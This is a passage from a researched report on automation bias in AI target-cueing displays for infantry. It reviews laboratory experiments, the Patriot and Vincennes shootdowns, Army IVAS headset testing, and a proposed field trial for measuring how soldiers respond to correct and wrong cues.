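In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The groups were small (the percentages fit 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11), but the difference is too large to explain by chance. The students who had seen misses also checked the system more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the others.

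When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. A soldier may not be able to learn this way safely, because the first man his detector misses may shoot him.

The training did not help students catch the other kind of error, a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more when it reported no fault.

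Students seem to have learned to distrust only the specific function that had failed. A soldier whose training included false boxes but no missed targets may therefore check boxes carefully and still neglect an unmarked tree line. Bahner and colleagues recommend including failures of every function in training, but their experiment did not test this.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a newer version of the simulation to test whether an early wrong diagnosis protects people against a later one. They warned all 88 students that the aid was imperfect. For half of them, its first diagnosis was wrong. It then worked properly for 5 or 20 faults before giving a final wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 students who had seen the early error, 2 followed the final wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20.4%).

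Students who had experienced the early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis, against 92% for the others, without taking significantly longer. The experiment measured whether students followed wrong advice, but not whether the early failure also led them to reject correct advice. Disuse is a possible side effect, because the trust of students who experienced the failure fell sharply and, even after 15 correct diagnoses, was still lower than the other students'. Explaining why the aid errs can restore some of that trust, but the Fort Sill experiments showed that it can do so even when the trust isn't warranted.

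Telling people to look harder would not have prevented all the errors. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had called up every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five seem to have looked without properly taking in what they saw. An instructor who only confirms that a soldier looked at the man in the box would miss this kind of error, so asking the soldier what the man was holding would be a better test.

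Reichenbach's result shows that failure training can reduce how often people follow wrong advice, which is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that training cannot prevent it altogether. It is less certain that the benefit carries over to searching for people, because checking the right reading in the simulation was enough to tell whether the advice was correct, while a soldier can look straight at a shape in a hedge and still not know what it is. The soldiers in Graybeal's 2019 experiment had practised with inaccurate marks and later used such marks well, but the experiment did not test whether the practice was the reason.

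Instructors would have to plant detector errors in the training, especially if the detector is good. If one cue in 100 is false and each soldier sees 50 cues in a day's training, about 61% of soldiers (0.99⁵⁰) would finish the day without seeing a false one. On a range, unlike on patrol, instructors know where every target is, so they can show soldiers which targets the detector missed and which the soldiers missed themselves.

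### A little knowledge of AI

Armies often introduce new equipment with a short familiarisation course. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives some reason to worry about the effects of such a course. The researchers had about 9,000 adults in nine countries judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. Participants then saw an opinion from an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

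Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, coding experience, use of AI applications and exposure to news about AI. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% at middle scores and fell to 16% at the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

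The fall at the top is less secure than the rise. In the model, background b changes the log-odds of switching by

1.289b − 1.547b²

The formula peaks at a score (b) of about 0.42, but three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31. The 16% figure is for a score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.9. At the highest scores participants had, the formula gives about 19%, much the same as for people with no background. The raw averages peaked at a lower score, near the average, so the turning point is uncertain.

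Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and did not teach them anything, so the curve may not apply to soldiers on a course. If it did, two hours on how AI works could move a beginner up towards the peak and make him defer more. Changing an answer can also be the right choice, however. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that corrected an error instead of introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background increased. Those with more background seem to have been better at choosing when to defer. A short course would probably help more if it taught where one particular detector goes wrong instead of AI in general, though the survey did not compare the two.

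### West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets changed to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and the others in 9.0%. Those figures appear to cover every round with AI advice, and the advice was correct in about half of them. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the others, according to the researchers' model.

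Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their model offers little support for this explanation, because neither a person's background in AI nor their accuracy in the practice rounds helped predict who would follow wrong advice once the model accounted for which group they belonged to. The gap could also arise because the academy selects its cadets, or because the cadets answered three years after the comparison group, when AI tools and their mistakes were more familiar.

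Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The description made little difference to the comparison group. The advice was right equally often under both descriptions, so the cadets were trusting the description itself, although Kahn and colleagues see their response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. If soldiers do the same, an officer who tells them that a detector is "fully tested" needs to know that the tests covered the ground they are about to cross.

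The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, of which about 524 had AI advice by design, and the analysis covers nearly as many, 516. A cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept his answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The figure therefore probably can't show whether the cadets' advantage extended to disuse.

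### Practice without the display

A soldier can overrule a box wrongly drawn around a farmer only if he can recognise the farmer without help. He may lose some of that skill if the display does most of his searching. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared aids that automated different amounts of the work in the spacecraft simulation. People who had used the most automated aid had trouble when they had to return to working by hand.

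People who did better unaided also switched their answers less often. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The advice was right half the time, so the skilled group will have missed some corrections by resisting it. That group was, however, somewhat more willing to switch when the researchers described the AI as well tested (about 20% of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (16%).

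The Berlin experiments suggest a larger effect. Reichenbach and colleagues accepted only students who had passed a 45-minute test of managing faults without the aid. Even without an early failure, only 20% followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 74% in the 2008 experiment. The entry test may be one reason, but the two experiments differed in other ways, including how the aid had behaved just before the wrong diagnosis.

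Regular exercises with the display switched off would also give a unit a record of what its soldiers find and whom they misidentify unaided, which it needs to judge the detector.

### Two missile systems, two sets of habits

The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that can track aircraft and missiles, classify them and, in some modes, fire unless a person intervenes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the two services used this similar technology. The Army tended to trust the machine, while the Navy tended to trust its sailors, and both shot down aircraft they should have left alone.

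During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns. The system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

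As a safeguard, commanders then left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a missile was fired. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The ballistic missile did not exist, and the interceptor homed in on the F-18 instead.

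The added step failed because in that mode, an order that sounded like preparation was an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, and critics said the training consisted of rote drills that left little room for judgment. Success in the 1991 Gulf War had also made the Army confident. Hawley adds that after the war the Army cut crews' training and staffed them with less experienced people. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a mode that required a person to approve the shot, and someone did. Requiring human approval therefore does little if the rest of a soldier's training has taught them to approve quickly.

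The Air Force, which controlled the batteries, then barred them from firing without its specific permission. There were no more mistaken launches, but Hawley thinks this restriction took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, though no more arrived during that war.

The Army later changed the training too. Crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were still not much longer, that soldiers left the job before becoming experts, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script. This is some evidence that rehearsing known failures doesn't prepare people well for new ones.

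The Navy's experience shows that the opposite habit, trusting a system too little, is also dangerous. On an Aegis ship, several trained sailors help identify a contact, even when the system could do it automatically. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

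The comparison shows that both habits can lead to deaths, but it can't show which is safer, because it rests on a few accidents 15 years apart and doesn't count how often each crew avoided one. The Navy training manual quoted in the Georgetown report dates from 1991, so it isn't evidence of what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. The manual warns that equipment for identifying friends may malfunction, then says that the crew must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. In the earlier example of a village with 70 civilians, only 10 of the 82 people who returned "unknown" were enemies, so most of the people shot by a squad following such a rule would not be enemies.

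### From a missile crew to a rifle squad

An air-defence crew judges symbols on a screen and usually can't see the aircraft, so it has little except the machine's own data to check the machine against. A rifleman can often look directly at the person a cue marks, which should make the cue easier to check. But a missile crew works together at consoles, with a headquarters on the radio, while a rifleman may be the only one who can see both the box and the person it marks. He could also meet more cues in one patrol than a battery meets in a war. Hawley reports 11 Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles in 2003, including the two mistakes.

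A squad could still have a second soldier check the first one's judgment. Suppose the display draws boxes around 100 farmers and the first soldier wrongly accepts 20 of them as gunmen. If a second soldier judges those 20 for himself and is wrong one time in five, four farmers remain in danger. If he goes along with the first soldier half the time and judges for himself the other half, 12 remain in danger. The second soldier helps most if his own display shows no box and his comrade asks "what is that man doing?" instead of announcing a gunman. Working in pairs doesn't guarantee independent judgment, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

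A soldier acting alone could be required to see a weapon or a hostile act for himself before firing, and not to rely on a box alone. Any such rule will need an exception for self-defence, and the Tornado crew was killed under such an exception. The rule will therefore be weakest when soldiers have the least time to check. Squad leaders would also have to avoid the *Vincennes* problem, in which people under attack see evidence of the attack they expect, whatever the display shows.

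### What official rules require

International texts address over-trust but leave the training to each country. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. Under a provision that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. The provision is broad enough to cover a rifleman with cues in his glasses, but it does not specify how many hours he should train, what failures he should see or what test he should pass. A draft that a UN expert group on autonomous weapons produced in May 2025 calls for measures to detect and correct automation bias, in similarly general terms.

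US policy has long required "positive human control" over highly automated air defences. Hawley complains that nobody clearly defined the phrase, and that officials could treat the requirement as met if a person was sitting at the controls. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in 2023 after Hawley wrote, counts cueing potential targets to an operator among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. That definition would seem to cover a rifle sight that marks people, but it less obviously covers glasses that can't fire anything.

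### A possible training sequence

The table sets out a course that fits this evidence. "Untested" means that none of the experiments described here isolated the step's effect.

| Step | What soldiers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search and identify people without cues until they reach a set standard | Untested as a remedy for over-trust |
| 2 | Learn how often the detector is right, and in which conditions | Tested with a friend-identification aid, where a true figure improved reliance; a general warning did little |
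| 3 | Meet planted false boxes, then see what was really there | Tested in process control, where it made people check more and follow less wrong advice |
| 4 | Meet planted misses, then see whom they walked past | Tested in process control, where it reduced missed faults |
| 5 | Meet both kinds of failure, unannounced, in different terrain and light | Untested; Bahner and colleagues recommend covering every function |
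| 6 | Practise the squad's rule for confirming a target while short of time | Untested; the Patriot cases show how such a rule can fail |
| 7 | Repeat steps 1 to 5 at intervals and after software updates | Untested; the Berlin experiments followed people for hours, not months |

Instructors should mix the planted failures with plenty of correct cues, in roughly the proportions soldiers will meet. A course in which half the boxes are false could teach soldiers to ignore a detector that is nearly always right.

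Software updates may be the hardest thing for training to keep up with. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that Tesla sent drivers new versions of its driver-assistance software with no test and a written summary they could ignore. They recommend that organisations consider requiring users to requalify. After an update, a soldier's detector might stop drawing boxes around scarecrows and start drawing them around men with fishing rods, and a squad trained on the old version would be checking for the wrong mistake.

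## What the experiments can say about soldiers in the field

The engineering students in Berlin who learned to catch a faulty aid did so in a laboratory, over a few hours. A soldier might have to catch one after two nights with little sleep, while walking, with a rifle pointed at him. Most experiments on target cues differ from combat in the same ways. Some of these differences probably make cues look better than they would be in the field and others make them look worse, so nobody can correct for them just by assuming that cues would work less well in the field.

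### Who took part, and what they faced

The table compares seven of the main experiments. It includes both of the Army's virtual checkpoint experiments, *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* and the later one by Gardony, Whitig and Okano. "Stakes" means the consequences of a mistake for the participant.

| Experiment | Participants | Display | Source of cues | How often a target appeared | Wrong cues | Stakes |
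|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues, 1998 | 16, half of them Army personnel | Glasses imitating a helmet display | Scripted | Every trial; the nuclear device in one in ten | None | None |
| Virginia Tech, 2003 | 12 military police soldiers | Aid on a rifle | Scripted | 10 enemies and 5 friends per run | Varied between runs | None, though the ammunition was live |
| First checkpoint experiment, 2022 | 40 soldiers | Virtual-reality headset | Scripted | Every trial | Three or four in view at any time | None |
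| Warden and colleagues, 2023 | 56 students | See-through headset | Scripted | Every trial, except when the cue was wrong | Two of 12 trials with each cue, for 28 students | None |
| Raikwar, 2024 | 53 people | See-through headset | Working detector | Every trial | About one trial in nine, for 25 people | None |
| Gardony and colleagues, 2024 | 29 soldiers | Virtual-reality headset | Scripted | Every trial; half were enemies | Threat estimate least accurate at long range | Points |
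| Graybeal and colleagues, 2024 | 29 soldiers | Monitor | Scripted | Every trial | 90 of 150 trials, with the mark 1 to 5 degrees off | None |

Only Raikwar's participants used a detector that made real mistakes, rather than ones the experimenters had scripted, and they were looking for toy blocks. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues reported in 2026 on experiments in which people made shooting decisions with Athena AI's software, a rare test of a commercial product.

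Scripted errors are often random, so they leave out two effects of the patterns in a real detector's errors. At the first checkpoint, each civilian had a one-in-three chance of being marked on every trial, so soldiers could learn how often the marks were wrong but not which people were likely to be wrongly marked. A real detector that mistakes a scarecrow for a man once will probably do so each time the squad passes, and the squad can learn to expect that. But a real detector may also fail most in deep shade, where soldiers can't see well enough to correct it.

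Targets were also far more common in the experiments than in the field. At the first checkpoint, each soldier judged 72 approaching men in a single two-hour session, half of them enemies. In Graybeal's experiment, every scene held exactly one gunman. A real sentry may watch for weeks without seeing an enemy. People miss rare things more often, so soldiers without cues would probably do worse in the field than they did in these experiments, and cues could help them more. But when targets are rare, a larger share of the cues are false. None of the experiments in the table measured which effect is larger.

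### Tired, moving and at risk

Both checkpoint experiments excluded data that suggested drowsiness. In the first, the researchers dropped every trial in which the soldier never looked at the approaching man or took more than five seconds to do so, because equipment faults or drowsiness might have spoiled the data. This removed 12% of trials. The rule is sensible in a laboratory, but an army would most want a cue to help soldiers like a drowsy sentry who takes six seconds to notice a man walking towards him.

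If boxes alerted drowsy soldiers, the researchers should have discarded fewer trials when the boxes were on, but the share they discarded did not differ significantly between the displays. This is weak evidence against such an effect, because equipment faults caused some of the losses, and boxes on three or four civilians would have done little to alert a drowsy soldier to the right man.

The soldiers in the first checkpoint experiment sat throughout, as did the students in Colorado. In virtual reality the software has the exact position of every figure, so a box doesn't have to lag behind its target, as it can on real glasses when the wearer turns his head. Graybeal's inaccurate marks come closer to that problem, and they still helped. But his soldiers were steering a sensor across flat, open ground with no buildings or plants to hide the gunman, and they could zoom in to check. A soldier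 moving on foot with a rifle in his hands has fewer ways to recover from a misplaced box.

Danger could change the results in either direction. It leaves less time to check a cue, and haste probably explains many of the errors in the second checkpoint experiment. But a soldier who will have to answer for a death may check more carefully than one pressing a trigger on a games controller. At the first checkpoint, soldiers called 31% of the friends enemies and only 15% of the enemies friends. Most of those mistakes involved uniforms that were hard to tell apart, but it is hard to believe that soldiers at a real gate would shoot at nearly a third of the friends they saw.

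### Fifty-six trials

Some of the most striking figures come from very few trials. In the 2023 experiment by Warden and colleagues, the 13% accuracy with a wrong arrow comes from 56 trials, two for each of 28 students. If those trials were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 24%. They probably weren't independent, because a student who accepted one wrong arrow was more likely to accept the other. If each student's two answers had always matched, there would be only 28 independent observations, and the range would widen to between 5% and 29%.

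Even 29% is far below the 89% that students scored with correct arrows, so they clearly did much worse when the arrow was wrong. Their exact score with wrong arrows is uncertain, and so is anything calculated from it. The arrow's break-even reliability is 68% if that score is 13%, 71% if it is 5%, and 60% if it is 29%.

Laboratories test such unreliable cues so that an experiment can produce enough errors in an afternoon. A detector that is wrong once in 100 cues would need 5,600 cued trials to produce 56 wrong cues, or 200 trials for each of the 28 students. As a result, researchers know least about how people use very reliable detectors, which soldiers have most reason to stop checking. Warden and colleagues list the scripted errors and the lack of expert users among the limits of their work.

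### Boxes with little to trust

The first checkpoint experiment has a different weakness. The software always marked the approaching soldier, but it also marked about a third of the ten or so civilians in view. The chance that a marked figure was the soldier was therefore

1 / (1 + 10/3) = 23%

Without marks, a figure picked at random had a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being the soldier. A mark raised that chance to only 23%, so people had almost no reason to follow it. People in the Colorado room had a strong reason to follow the arrow, because it raised the chance that a particular object was the target from about 2% to 83%.

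The marks also appeared on both friends and enemies, so even a soldier who trusted them completely would have learned nothing about whom to shoot. The false marks were easy to dismiss because they were on civilians, who wore no camouflage and stayed out of the central corridor. The researchers acknowledge that so many false marks may have reduced trust and reliance. The experiment is useful evidence about whether marks distract soldiers, but it gives almost none about whether soldiers trust them too much. Testing for over-trust would require false marks on people whom soldiers could mistake for enemies.

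### What happened when infantry tested IVAS

The US Army has tested a headset, IVAS 1.0, with infantry in conditions much closer to war. In May and June 2022, at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its existing equipment, according to DOT&E. Soldiers also used both sets of equipment, by day and night, on three live-fire ranges. They shot alone from fixed positions on one, moved in pairs on another, and moved as squads on the third.

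The company was more successful in its missions with the equipment it already had than with IVAS. On the range for pairs, soldiers hit fewer targets with IVAS and engaged them more slowly. DOT&E's public summary gives no figures for hits or times and refers readers to a separate report for details.

Most of the soldiers had at least one physical symptom, such as disorientation, dizziness, eyestrain, headache, nausea or neck strain. They preferred their existing goggles. Their reasons included the new device's bulk, unreliability, display quality and poor performance in low light, as well as limited peripheral vision, difficulty shooting and an inability to tell friend from foe.

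None of the components that DOT&E lists for IVAS 1.0 finds targets for the soldier, so this is not good evidence against AI cues. The symptoms include "tunnel vision", but it is listed with physical complaints such as neck strain, so it could just as well mean a narrow view through the display as attention fixed on a symbol. Soldiers who couldn't tell friend from foe may simply have had a poor image.

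Even if IVAS had cued targets, the test could not have isolated the effect of the cues, because the headset also changed the picture, the field of view, the weight on the soldier's neck and the way he aimed. Suppose soldiers hit 60 targets out of 100 with ordinary goggles. If a dim picture and a sore neck reduced their hits by 20 and good cues added 10, they would hit 50 with the headset. An army might see the drop of 10 and conclude that the cues had failed.

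### Little testing, then storage

Later versions had less testing. According to DOT&E, the Army never put version 1.1 through an operational test, and in fiscal year 2024 it held only internal events for version 1.2. In one of these, in August 2024, the Army used two infantry squads in Washington state to examine whether the headset fitted with the soldiers' weapons, how well its sensors worked and whether its network could support robots. DOT&E recommended a test in a realistic and stressful environment, but the Army cancelled its planned test.

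GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reported in June that the Army might still use some of the nearly 10,000 stored headsets for testing. In its annual assessment the following month, GAO wrote that the Army could not update the headsets or reuse their components, and criticised it for producing them with little evidence from operational tests that they met soldiers' needs. Chomsky's *U.S. Army to place nearly 10,000 IVAS headsets in storage* adds that version 1.2 did only slightly better than 1.0 when soldiers tried it at Fort Drum and on the Mexican border, but gives no measurements.

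The Pentagon's Inspector General found in 2022 that the Army had not defined suitable measures of whether soldiers would accept IVAS, according to the Congressional Research Service. Better measures would be useful, because a headset can't help soldiers who don't use it. But acceptance is a poor guide to how well soldiers use cues. In the tank experiment by Monfort and colleagues, people trusted the two displays about equally, even though one made them miss more tanks.

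### What is public about SBMC

As of early December 2026, no public account of an SBMC test reports how soldiers responded to wrong or missing cues. The Rangers who tried Anduril's first version in August gave feedback on the equipment, and the company describes changes to weight, controls, night vision and field of view. Anduril later told DefenseScoop that those headsets were still its own property, not formal deliveries to the Army. Advanced software is due in 2027.

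Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril secures $159 million contract* says that, according to Anduril, soldiers had used its software on IVAS 1.2 headsets in four exercises, including demonstrations in which they controlled drones from the headset. The article gives no results for target cues. Terrill reports that Rivet's glasses were first meant to help infantrymen with targeting and navigation, but describes no test of target cues either.

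The Army may have measured these responses without publishing them. Earlier IVAS prototypes were tested in 2020 and 2021, and DOT&E put its findings on whether soldiers could tell enemies from friends in an edition of its report that is not public. DOT&E has said it will cover SBMC in future annual reports. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could ask GAO for an independent study of SBMC's benefits and its drawbacks, such as physical impairment and cognitive overload. Congress could ask GAO to cover over-trust as well.

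### A trial that could decide between the views

A useful field trial would have infantry squads patrol similar ground in three conditions: with their existing goggles, with the new headset and its target cues off, and with the new headset and its cues on. Comparing the goggles with the uncued headset would show the effect of the picture, weight and comfort, and comparing the headset with and without cues would show the effect of the cues. The IVAS tests had no condition that allowed the second comparison.

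The squads would first need some weeks of practice with the headset, or the trial would mostly measure their unfamiliarity with it. Some patrols should take place on the third day of an exercise, when soldiers are short of sleep. Every squad should work in all three conditions, in different orders, so that practice and fatigue don't favour one of them.

Role players would act as villagers and enemies, with the laser rifles and sensor vests that armies already use for training. Most people on each route would be harmless, and many patrols would meet no enemy at all. The role players would carry position transmitters, so researchers could remove the box from a chosen gunman or add one to a chosen farmer while the real detector handled everyone else. The same farmer, holding the same shovel, would be boxed for some patrols and unboxed for others, so any increase in shots at him when boxed would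 be the effect of the box.

Some patrols would also include a threat that the display never marks, such as a dummy bomb or a second gunman, close to a man with a rifle. The display would draw a box around that man on only some of these patrols. Unlike the trials in the 1998 Illinois experiment, the patrol would continue after the squad dealt with him, so soldiers could still report the unmarked threat. Tracking soldiers' eyes, and asking them afterwards what each person was holding, would help distinguish those who never looked at the threat from those who looked without noticing it.

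Each view predicts a different result when the cues are on rather than off:

| View | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Cues help soldiers find more | Squads find more gunmen, or find them sooner, over the whole patrol |
| Cues narrow what soldiers notice | Squads miss the unmarked threat more often when the man near it is boxed |
| Soldiers follow wrong cues | Squads shoot the boxed farmer more often than the same farmer unboxed |
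| Soldiers ignore correct cues | Squads fail to act on boxed gunmen they had time to deal with, and find few more than they do without cues |

The trial would have to be large. Suppose squads shoot an unboxed farmer in 5% of encounters and a boxed one in 15%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 140 encounters in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Members of a squad influence one another, so each patrol should count as one encounter, even though nine soldiers take part. A US rifle company has nine rifle squads. If each patrol met one such farmer, each squad would have to make 16 patrols in each condition. At two patrols a day, all three conditions would take 24 days. That is a minimum, because repeated patrols by the same squad aren't fully independent.

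A field test needs even more patrols when targets are rare. If one patrol in four encountered a gunman, 144 patrols would produce only 36 encounters, enough to reveal a very large improvement in finding gunmen but not a modest one. The Army might need several companies of soldiers for the test. It spent about $1.8 billion on IVAS without learning how such cues affect soldiers in the field.

No trial with laser rifles can reproduce the fear of being killed, so even a clear result would leave some doubt about whether it holds in combat. The result would also apply only to the software the squads used. According to Defence Industry Europe, Anduril says it has cut the time for a software update from two days to 15 minutes and can send new versions to the field daily. The Army would have to keep the detector unchanged during the trial, then repeat at least the encounters in which it marks a farmer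 or misses a gunman whenever an update changed what it marks.
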